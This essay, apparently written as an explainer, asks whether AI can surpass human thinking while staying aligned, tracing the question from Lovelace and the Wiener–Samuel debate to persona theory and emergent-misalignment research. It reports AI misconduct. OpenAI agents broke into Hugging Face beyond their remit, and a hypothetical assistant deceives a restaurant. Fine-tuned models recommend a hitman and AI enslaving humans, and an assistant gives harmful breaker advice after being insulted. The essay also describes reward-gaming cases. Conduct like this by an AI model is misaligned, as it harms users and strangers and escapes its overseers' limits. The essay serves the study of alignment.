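# Can AI exceed human thought and stay aligned with human goals and values?

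## What would it mean to exceed human thought and stay aligned?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned if it tries to do what people want, or what is right by human standards. Researchers use the word "alignment" both for this property and for the work of producing it. That work matters most for superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because people could not count on noticing or correcting its mistakes. Since 1960, scientists and philosophers have argued over whether such a machine would still have its makers' purposes and habits of mind, or whether a machine that learns could form strategies, concepts and goals that its makers never had.

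For much of the history of computing, the question mattered little in practice. Kahn (2022) explains in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* that with traditional software, people chose the goal and also wrote out every step the computer should take to reach it. Machines could still do the wrong thing, because people give careless instructions. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell remembers an old computer with a command called DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), which tried to work out what the user had meant by a faulty instruction. She sees in it a small version of the alignment problem. The problem has grown since then, because the developers of current AI systems no longer write the steps.

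### Three senses of exceeding human thought

People who say AI will exceed human thought may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that AI does familiar work better. A system might check ten thousand contracts overnight, or read X-rays with fewer errors than a radiologist. A specialist reviewing the results would recognise every step and could have done the same with enough time. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises two of his categories that fit here. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on jobs that split into parts.

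A larger claim is that AI finds solutions no person had found. People may well understand such a solution once they have it, just as most readers can follow a clever argument they would never have invented. In November 2026, for instance, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the prime numbers. The proof passed every check set out in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

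The most ambitious claim is that AI could have concepts no person could grasp. A dog cannot learn what a mortgage is, and people might be just as unable to learn some of a machine's ideas. Bostrom's third category, quality superintelligence, comes closest to this because it covers intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot carry out at all. But people who cannot do a task may still be able to understand the result once somebody else has done it, and a result that nobody understands yet is not necessarily beyond human understanding. Mathematicians cannot yet make sense of Alpöge's proof, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, but it consists of millions of lines of computer code, and Alpöge himself suspects that most of it is unnecessary.

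By December 2026 the strongest models do much skilled work faster than people and have begun to find things that people had missed, but their performance is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs on the software that runs finished models. AP (2026), citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a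 year earlier. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an outside evaluator, had found most informative.

This unevenness makes it hard to say when AI has overtaken people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the exact date may not matter much, because a system becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses people in enough respects, even if it remains worse in others.

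### Goal alignment and value alignment

Pachocki also divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment means that the system tries to accomplish the task people set it. To do this, it has to know whose instructions to follow when they conflict, and it has to try to understand what the person wants. Value alignment means that the system holds broad principles and acts on them in situations its training never covered, including when its instructions are unclear, when someone is trying to mislead it, or when it believes no one is watching.

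Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to book a table for four on Saturday at a restaurant that is full. The assistant understands the request, calls the restaurant, pretends to be another guest, cancels that guest's booking and takes the table. It has goal alignment because it got the man what he asked for. It lacks value alignment because it wasn't guided by the principle that one should not lie to strangers and take what is theirs. A new rule against cancelling other people's bookings would prevent this at restaurants, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from using some other deception to get a seat on a sold-out train.

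Pachocki describes a similar failure that really happened. In what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. The agents kept to one boundary, against manipulating people into giving them access, but took other actions that were out of scope and violated the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. For him, the fundamental difficulty of alignment is generalization, which is how what a model learns in training carries over to new situations. He admits that the line between the two kinds of alignment can blur, since anyone who truly cares about a goal will try to infer the values behind it. Arguably, the man never wanted a table on those terms, but the assistant would have had to know that without being told. "Value alignment" refers to that knowledge together with a readiness to act on it.

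Aligning AI with human values raises the question of whose values to use. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the word "values" causes trouble and proposes "preferences" instead, in a passage that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*. He wants machines that bring him the right pizza and "don't accidentally destroy the human race". They would learn to predict which life each person would prefer, treating those predictions as uncertain, rather than follow a single built-in moral code. Russell points out that a machine could get most moral dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe, and that the survival of the human race is not a dilemma. Pachocki sets a much higher standard of honesty, integrity and "love for humanity". A system could meet Russell's standard but not Pachocki's, so the claim that an AI "has human values" means little unless we know which standard the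 speaker is using.

### How people make a current model

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes the basic way to train a language model, with a long first stage on a very large body of data and then a stage that uses human judgements. Developers have since added extensive training on hard problems, along with reasoning that the model writes out for itself. In practice the later stages overlap. Every stage uses human material, but in different forms and amounts.

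The first stage is pretraining. A model starts as an enormous collection of numbers that encode nothing useful. Developers give it a huge body of text and have it repeatedly predict the next word or part of a word. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Over many repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument. It also learns to simulate personas, which are characters with stable traits, so it can continue a text in the voice of a nurse or a swindler. Although people wrote most of the text, no person designs the procedures the model develops to make its predictions. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and compares studying a model's insides to neuroscience, since researchers can find small mechanisms but cannot describe how the whole works in a way they fully understand.

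A pretrained model continues text, so it may continue a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which has the model try things out and strengthens whatever scores well. In the version Ngo and colleagues describe, people judge the model's answers, and a scoring function learned from those judgements then scores millions more. Developers may also write down the conduct they want in a document called a "spec" or a "constitution". People supply the examples, judgements and principles, but another AI usually evaluates the model's actions against the document, as Pachocki notes.

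A human judgement also captures only part of what the person wants. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, and the people judging it rewarded this because it looked like a grasp.

Reinforcement learning on hard tasks needs even less from people. The model attempts a mathematical or programming problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. Developers choose the tasks and the check, which together set the objective. The objective is the score or rule that training pushes the system to satisfy, and it may differ from what the system comes to pursue. Nobody has to provide a worked solution, and the model can succeed by a method that no person has used. Mitchell's column in Quanta Magazine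 describes an example with a much simpler machine. A programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture connected it to a network that rewarded speed and penalised knocks on the front bumper. The vacuum cleaner learned to drive backward. The programmer's objective failed to express his purpose, and the machine found its solution through its own trials. In language models, this kind of training is now spreading from mathematics and coding contests to messy real-world work, where a good check is much harder to write. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, discusses this shift.

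The last ingredient is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. The model learns the language it reasons in during pretraining, mostly from text written by people. Later training strengthens the chains of thought that end in success, and this largely determines how the reasoning proceeds. Pachocki explains that OpenAI tries not to grade the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention from the people who read it. As a side effect, nobody at this stage teaches the model to reason as a person would, and it is free to take whatever steps turn out to work.

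### Thinking like us and wanting what we want

The two sides of the old dispute weigh these factors differently. One side holds that machines made by humans will reflect human goals and stay close to human thinking. On this view, people write the text, choose the tasks and set the standards, so a model can only rework what they have put in, and its mistakes will trace back to them.

The opposing view is that a learning system can reason toward goals that humans could not conceive of. Training keeps whatever works, whether or not a person would have thought of it, and nothing guarantees that a system will acquire the goals its makers intended. Pachocki leans toward this view, warning that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, people cannot assume that it follows human principles by default.

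Both views tend to conflate the claim that an AI thinks like us, which is about concepts and methods, with the claim that it wants what we want, which is about goals. Wanting need not imply feeling anything. Ngo and colleagues offer a definition that works for machines: a system plans toward a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Each claim can be true or false independently of the other, so four combinations are possible.

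| | Wants what we want | Wants something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks like us** | An assistant that reads a contract as a careful lawyer would and warns its client about a bad clause | An assistant that behaves like a swindler from its training text and talks pensioners out of their savings |
| **Thinks unlike us** | A system that designs a medicine by a route no chemist can follow and keeps to every limit the doctors set | A superintelligence that uses the world's resources to make paper clips |

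Both examples in the top row are people. The honest lawyer and the swindler share a language, a culture and a way of reasoning, so human-like thought does not guarantee good ends. A model that learned from the writings of both could in principle take after either. The paper clip example comes from a thought experiment by Bostrom, which Mitchell retells. Someone gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paper clips as possible, and the machine pursues it so ably that it gathers all the world's resources and humanity dies out.

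The medicine designer is the case people hope for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends something like it in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He grants that alien motives would be dangerous in a system that pursues its own long-term ends as hard as it can. But he argues that nobody needs to build such a system, because the goal is roughly an AI that follows instructions safely, and he thinks this leaves more room for motives unlike ours.

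Mitchell doubts that the two claims can be separated so cleanly in practice. She argues that human intelligence is tightly connected with goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests intelligence could exist alone and have goals inserted afterwards. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would more likely have to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing, as people do. But her evidence comes from human minds, and a model that learns from human text and then from automatic checks develops very differently.

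## Does a machine contain only what its makers put into it?

The belief that a machine can only give back what people put into it is older than the electronic computer. In the early 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She said that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything", but that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

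The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted this as "Lady Lovelace's Objection" and tried to answer it. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machine she knew and had not ruled out one that could learn. Turing added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any digital machine that learns.

One stronger version of the objection holds that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing responded by asking how anyone can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what a teacher taught them. Another holds that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out in a hurry what they would do. He expected critics to credit the surprise to his own mind rather than to the machine, but he thought their deeper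 mistake was to assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. For example, the rules of chess determine the best opening move, but someone who has just learned the rules has no idea what that move is.

Turing proposed building a simple program, comparable to a child's mind, and teaching it through orders, rewards and punishments. He saw that this might look paradoxical, because learning seems to change a machine's rules, yet those rules already fix how it will react to anything that happens to it. He answered that learning changes only a set of temporary rules, which the fixed rules govern. He warned that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even if the teacher could partly predict its behaviour.

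### Wiener against Samuel

Ten years later the argument resumed in the journal *Science*, and by then a machine that learned existed. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. He noticed that people concluded from this view that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can step in whenever they like.

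Wiener thought both the view and the conclusion were wrong. His evidence was checkers (draughts) programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could beat their programmers. He wrote that their tactics could be quite unforeseen and that they showed originality even in how they weighted each part of their strategy.

Wiener did concede that people may be unable to build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand. But understanding it may take them years, while the machine may act in seconds. A driver with working brakes can still hit a wall if he sees it too late. Wiener also compared the makers of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand up because they don't sense the position of their legs. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to people who don't know when to press it. Wiener therefore wanted makers to be quite sure beforehand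 that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written the checkers program, disagreed in a reply in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints a passage in which he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put into it, apart from the odd malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. To believe otherwise, Samuel wrote, one must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. The press also covered the dispute. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts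 assure readers that electronic brains pose no threat.

Samuel held to his opinion for the rest of his career. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) recalled that in 1952 Wiener himself had seen no independent will in machines, only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought that this was still true and that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. But between Wiener's two papers, in February 1956, Samuel had gone on television to demonstrate a computer that learned.

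### How the checkers program learned

In 1959 Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explained how the program worked. It looked at least three moves ahead, and sometimes as many as twenty. It assumed that the opponent would always make the reply that hurt it most, and it chose the move that led to the best board it could still be sure of reaching. Since it could rarely see to the end of the game, it needed a way to score unfinished boards. It used a weighted sum:

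score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

A feature is something the program can count, such as how many more pieces it has than its opponent, or how many more squares it can move to. Its weight sets how much it matters. Besides the piece count, the program had a list of 38 features. It used 16 at a time and replaced the least useful ones with others from the list.

Samuel supplied the list but did not know the right weights, or in many cases even whether a feature should count for or against a player. To find out, he had the program play against itself as Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its weights during play. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had earlier given a board with the score it now got by looking ahead from the next position. Looking further ahead gives a more reliable score, so if the new score was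 higher, the old one had been too low. Alpha then gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. If the new score was lower, it did the reverse. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. When Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end.

As an example with invented counts, suppose the program has just two adjustable features, each with a starting weight of 1. Mobility is its lead in squares it can move to, and advancement is its lead in men far up the board. Over 20 comparisons, Alpha records how often each feature points the same way as the correction. Mobility points the same way 15 times and the opposite way 5 times, which gives a correlation of (15 − 5) ÷ 20 = 0.5. Advancement points the same way 9 times and the opposite way 11 times, which gives −0.1.

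Samuel's rule turns these correlations into weights. If one correlation is *n* times the size of another, its feature gets 2ⁿ times the weight, and a negative correlation reverses the feature's sign. Here 0.5 is five times 0.1, so mobility gets 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of advancement, and advancement now counts against a board. If advancement's weight keeps its size of 1, mobility's weight is 32 and advancement's is −1.

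Now let the program choose between two boards on which the players have equal pieces.

| | Mobility | Advancement | Score with the starting weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Board A** | 1 | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 32 − 4 = 28 |
| **Board B** | 3 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 96 − 0 = 96 |

The program would have chosen board A at the start, but after learning it chooses board B. Nobody picked the numbers 32 and −1 or told the program to stop pushing its men forward.

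The real program updated its correlations after every move instead of every 20 and handled many more features, but it set its weights in the same way. After 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments, the largest weight, 2¹⁸ (262,144), belonged to a feature that combined freedom of movement with control of the centre. The twelfth largest weight was 16. An earlier version had learned erratically. During 28 games, at least 20 different features held the top place at some point, and two of them lost it and returned with their signs reversed.

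Samuel set one weight by hand, the value of having more pieces, and the program could not change it. He described it as one of the instructions "defining its task". If he reversed its sign, the program would play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and its learning would only make it better at that. He had another reason to fix it. Alpha adjusted its weights to make each score agree with a later one, and a program that only counted the squares on the board would achieve perfect agreement, because that number never changes, while learning nothing about checkers.

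### Two meanings of "put in"

Samuel put in the task and the rule for learning, but not the strategy. Wiener's later book *God and Golem, Inc*, which discusses Samuel's program, defines learning in similar terms. A system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones learns if it adjusts how it does this so that it does better by some criterion of merit. The maker has to supply the criterion, but the method emerges from the adjustments.

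Samuel answered this with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. The weights followed from his rules, so in a sense they were his. This is literally true for a program that plays only against itself, because a computer that follows fixed rules from a fixed starting point, with no element of chance, will arrive at the same weights every time. But Samuel could not have written those weights down in advance. Saying that he put them in makes the mistake Turing described, of assuming that a person who knows the rules also knows everything that follows from them. And when the program played against other people, their moves added information that Samuel had never had.

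"Put in" can therefore mean that people supplied whatever caused the machine's behaviour, or that they chose or foresaw that behaviour. Samuel was right in the causal sense, but this should reassure nobody, since it would be equally true of a program that ruined its owner. To calm Wiener's fears, he needed the claim to hold in the second sense, and his own program is a counterexample. Alpha began to penalize advancement because of a running average, which involves no magic or will.

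Samuel's later description of the program fits this reading. In a draft epilogue to his checkers papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he noted that no one had told the program how much weight expert players gave to each feature, so it had to infer the weights itself. He called this "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method had merit. He may have been right about the method, but the program still found a strategy that its programmer did not have.

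However, the program's originality was narrow. It could discover that mobility mattered more than advancement, but Samuel based much of his list of features on what good players look for, and he found no satisfactory way to make the program invent its own. Its middle game was good, but its openings were weak and it never learned to play conventionally. After 28 games, it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

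Samuel knew of another approach that would not depend on such a list, which was to train a randomly connected network through reward and punishment. He expected this to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines, but he set it aside because the networks people could build at the time were far smaller than those of animals. Today's language models come from that approach.

### Grown or designed?

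Pachocki says that AI is grown more than designed. He sees even OpenAI's large training runs as experiments. The results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and the results become harder to interpret as the models become more capable.

The makers of a language model specify less of it than Samuel did of his checkers program. Samuel named the features his program used, such as mobility and control of the centre, so anyone who opened it could read how much weight each one got. Nobody writes such a list for a language model. Training shapes both which features the model picks out in a text and how much each one counts, and the resulting numbers have no labels.

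Three days after Pachocki's essay, a Chinese commentator writing as 底线思维 ("bottom-line thinking") attacked the idea in Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us". The commentator argues that calling AI "grown" quietly recasts the engineer as a gardener, who can blame the seed or the weather when something goes wrong. The commentator replies that people write the loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces), filter the data, choose the procedure that makes the adjustments, approve the computing budget, and decide when training stops and when the model goes on sale. In this view, only the layer of representations in the middle remains unexplained.

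This is convincing as an argument about responsibility. A company that releases a model it does not understand has still chosen to release it, and "it grew that way" is a poor excuse. Pachocki doesn't offer that excuse, though. He wants developers to limit how far they scale up their systems based on how confident they are that the systems are safe, which makes sense only if developers are responsible for what they build.

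The list proves much less about what a model contains. Samuel also wrote every step of his learning rule, but he could not have predicted the weights it would produce. People can define each adjustment exactly without knowing what a trillion of them will produce.

The commentator's best point is that people can control things they can't explain. Nobody can trace every cause of a financial crisis, yet nobody concludes that markets have escaped human control and that the world must shut its exchanges. The point is sound but limited. People brewed beer reliably for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, but a brewer can taste a bad batch and pour it away, whereas a financial crisis often ruins people before any regulator acts. Control without understanding depends on noticing trouble in time, which is where Wiener thought it would fail. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face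 even though the company had written their objectives, chosen their training data and had the power to switch them off.

Following Kant, the commentator in Huxiu holds that anything able to act on our world must be something we can in principle know, and adds that people can truly know what they themselves have made. The commentator illustrates this with a story from the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, in which a craftsman named Yanshi presents King Mu with a puppet that sings and dances. When the puppet flirts with the king's concubines, the furious king wants Yanshi put to death. Yanshi takes the puppet apart and shows him that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer.

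But neither Wiener nor Pachocki claims that machines are unknowable in principle. Wiener granted that people might understand any machine sooner or later. Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalize and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Like the commentator, he is describing a gap in present knowledge. Yanshi's remedy would have worked better on the checkers program than on a language model. Anyone with the model's file can read every number in it and still be unable to tell what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried.

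### What survives of Samuel's argument

Samuel was right that everything in a machine has a source. Its behaviour follows from its program, data and experience, and the people who supply these and deploy the machine are responsible for the result. The Chinese commentator's list of human decisions shows that this is still true of the largest systems.

People can build a machine without devising its strategies or being able to control it. Samuel's program already used strategies that were not his, and current models go further because they also learn what to look for. Whether their makers can control them depends on how quickly people notice a mistake and whether they can still undo it.

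Samuel's claim about intentions is harder to apply to current systems. He had some justification for saying that his program's purpose was his own, because it was a fixed weight in the program that learning could not change. Ordinary training of a language model doesn't fix any part of the model in this way. Developers score the model against an objective that is outside it, and training can change any of the numbers that produce its behaviour. They can therefore be certain which objective they trained a model on without being certain what goals it has learned.

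## Does learning from human text make AI human-like?

Samuel gave his checkers program a list of features that good players look for. Developers give a language model far more human material, more writing than anyone could read in a hundred lifetimes. The best modern argument that machines made by humans will stay human is based on this training. A model can't predict what a jilted lover or a cornered politician will write next unless it learns something about love and politics. By the time it can do anything useful, it works with human concepts and can imitate human characters. Nobody has to program human purposes into it, because it learns them from the text.

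This argument is stronger than Samuel's because it doesn't require the makers to foresee what the machine will do. A child who grows up in Lyon will speak French, even if her parents never teach her grammar and can't predict what she will say.

### An author and its characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, developed the argument into a theory of how AI assistants behave. They do not claim that the idea is original, and several earlier writers had proposed it.

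The theory begins with pretraining. In one of its examples, a model continues a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job but doesn't know that he wants it himself. To write a believable next sentence, the model has to keep track of what Linda believes, what David wants and what he might do. After training on a vast number of such passages, the model's personas include real people, fictional characters and robots from films. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author, who has to understand the psychology of every character in a book.

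Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. They lay out the text as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. At first, the Assistant could be almost anyone, but each training example is evidence about who it is. A patient, accurate answer makes a helpful expert more likely and a rude or manipulative character less likely. Training never reduces the possibilities to one fixed character, so what a user writes can still change which version appears. According to the theory, a good way to predict what an AI assistant will do is to ask what this character would do.

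The theory therefore doesn't require the model to resemble a person. Animation software doesn't resemble a duck, but it can draw a duck whose moods a child can follow. If the theory is right, people can understand an AI assistant much as they understand one another, even though its neural network works quite differently from a brain.

### Signs of a human character

Some of the evidence comes from AI models mistakenly describing themselves as human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no obvious reason to reward such claims. They would make sense if the model bases the Assistant on human characters and sometimes fails to leave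 out human details that don't apply to an AI.

In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it, including a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", philosophers' favourite example of an inhuman goal. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training encouraged this goal. More likely, the model had read many human-written stories about dangerous AI and gave the Assistant the secret that such a character usually has.

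Researchers have also looked inside the models for "features", which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. When they artificially strengthen a feature that is active while a model reads about sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people, the Assistant starts to show that trait. One team found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, with helpful human professionals close to the Assistant's end. The same direction exists before post-training, so post-training seems to have placed the Assistant among characters the model already had. However, Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding features that models reuse from pretraining than at finding new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

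Some behaviour fits the theory badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, then apologised and said that it does. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of skill as an author. An author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too, and a model with conflicting ideas about the Assistant may write a character who contradicts himself. This is plausible, but a theory that attributes human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to the author's lack of skill is hard to refute. The theory would be more convincing if it explained results that other theories don't predict.

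### From bad code to a bad character

One such result surprised even researchers in the field. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks that were not in the training set.

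The researchers then asked it about other topics. When a user complained about their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. When a user was bored, it recommended looking through the medicine cabinet for expired pills. It also wrote that AI should enslave humans. Across eight such questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time after the same training, and weaker models hardly ever did. The researchers call this spread from a narrow task to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

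None of the training examples were about husbands or pills. According to the persona theory, a character who puts a security flaw in someone's program without telling them might be careless or might mean harm. Training on that character's answers makes the model more likely to take on either kind of character, and one who means harm will also give bad advice about marriage.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model initially assigns a 96% probability to the Assistant being a careful helper, and small probabilities to it being careless or malicious. The model then receives one answer with an unexplained security flaw. To update each probability, we multiply it by the chance that a character of that type would write the flawed answer, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

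| Character | Share before | Chance of writing the flaw unasked | Share after | Chance of writing the flaw on request | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful helper** | 96% | 1% | 39% | 60% | 96% |
| **Careless helper** | 3% | 30% | 37% | 60% | 3% |
| **Malicious helper** | 1% | 60% | 24% | 60% | 1% |

If nobody asked for the flaw, one example raises the malicious character's share from 1% to 24%. If the user asked for it, perhaps to teach a class on security, all three characters are equally likely to provide it and the shares stay the same. Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues think that treating it as pure updating on evidence is somewhat too strong. But the calculation predicts that the same code should do much less damage when the user asks for it.

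Betley and colleagues found just that. When they fine-tuned models on the same insecure code but had the user request it, the models did not show similar misconduct. This is better evidence than the hitman example because the code was identical in both cases. If the model had just learned a habit of producing harmful output, the habit should have spread either way. Developers can use this effect to protect a model during training, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

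Training on data other than code can produce the same effect. Other teams produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, which led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Others used examples of cheating on tasks. Betley and colleagues even produced it with numbers. They told a model to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, which it often did with numbers such as 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and trained a second model on the results. That model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the training data.

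Fine-tuning also strengthened a feature inside GPT-4o that researchers named the "toxic persona". Before this training, the feature was already active when the model read quotes from morally questionable characters. Turning it up or down makes the misconduct more or less common. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so safety training could not have created the persona.

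These results have limits. Answers to eight odd questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in use. Most of the training data came from other AI systems. One team found that the misconduct spread only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. A little further training on good examples undid much of the misconduct.

A sceptic could also say that the persona theory passes this test too easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than wicked, so if GPT-4o had only become a sloppy programmer, someone would surely have said that the theory predicted that. The complaint is fair, because the explanation came after the result. But the theory also accounts for a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states. The obvious link is that a person living in the nineteenth century would say both.

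### Learning from people in stories

If a model builds the Assistant from human characters, training the model on stories about people might change the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another with an everyday problem, such as planning a trip. In 5,900 of them, everyone is polite. In the other 100, the person who wants help suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

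Another AI then played a user who wanted advice on subjects such as medicine, cooking and home safety, in situations that had not appeared in the stories. The Assistant never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it halfway through. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the Assistant gave cautious advice at first, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it. A model trained only on polite stories gave harmful advice after insults 0.9% of the time.

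The Assistant also picked up things that no character said. In a second experiment, using the model Kimi-K2.6, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hinted that they disliked the work. One story described a helper's fingers pausing over the keys as if the air had thickened. After training on 4,000 such stories, the Assistant became less likely to pick a spreadsheet task when the researchers offered it a choice.

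Some characters influenced the Assistant more than others. When helpful characters often mentioned bees and dismissive characters often mentioned crows, the Assistant mostly picked up the habit of mentioning bees. It also adopted more habits and moral beliefs from characters with ties to Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters with ties to less prestigious universities. "Human-like" may therefore be too broad a description of the Assistant. It resembles some people more than others, and this can happen without anyone at the companies deciding that it should.

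These findings show how strongly human characters can shape an AI assistant, but they are hard to explain with the persona theory. Under that theory, a model that writes a story because a user asked for one is only doing its job, so training on such stories should teach it to write stories. Instead, the assistant itself began to act like the characters. *Story Imprinting* therefore suggests a possible conflict with the theory. The theory could still hold if the stories teach the model something about helpful people in general, and the Assistant counts as one of them. But that would make it much harder to predict what a model will learn from a given text.

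In the experiments, the final round of training was short and used only artificial stories. A few novels about resentful helpers, scattered among trillions of words of other text, might have no noticeable effect.

### Raising a character from the start

Developers could also use the theory to choose the character themselves. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) worried that values taught only in post-training are superficial. They wrote a constitution and had another AI use it to write comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, half of them harmful and half harmless. In each comment, a narrator reflects in the first person on what the document has said so far. The comments averaged 53 tokens (words or parts of words) and added only about half a percent to the training data.

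The researchers then trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. One version saw the comments throughout pretraining, another saw the same comments only near the end, and a third never saw them. All versions then received the same post-training, which taught the Assistant to talk like the narrator.

To test whether the values carried over to new situations, the researchers used moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training. In one, an AI discovers that someone has faked trial results for a life-saving drug, and it can report this or hide it to keep the drug available. The model that saw the comments from the start preferred the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model that never saw them, and 19 points less often than the one that saw them late. Its top priorities were truthfulness and justice, while the other two models' were learning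 and creativity. In a smaller model with less pretraining, these gaps were only about 2 and 4 points, so the benefit may grow with scale.

Post-training still mattered a great deal. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary example answers instead of ones in the narrator's style, much of the improvement on the dilemmas disappeared. The model had learned the character, but the Assistant had not become that character. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, adding comments near the end of pretraining worked at least as well as starting early.

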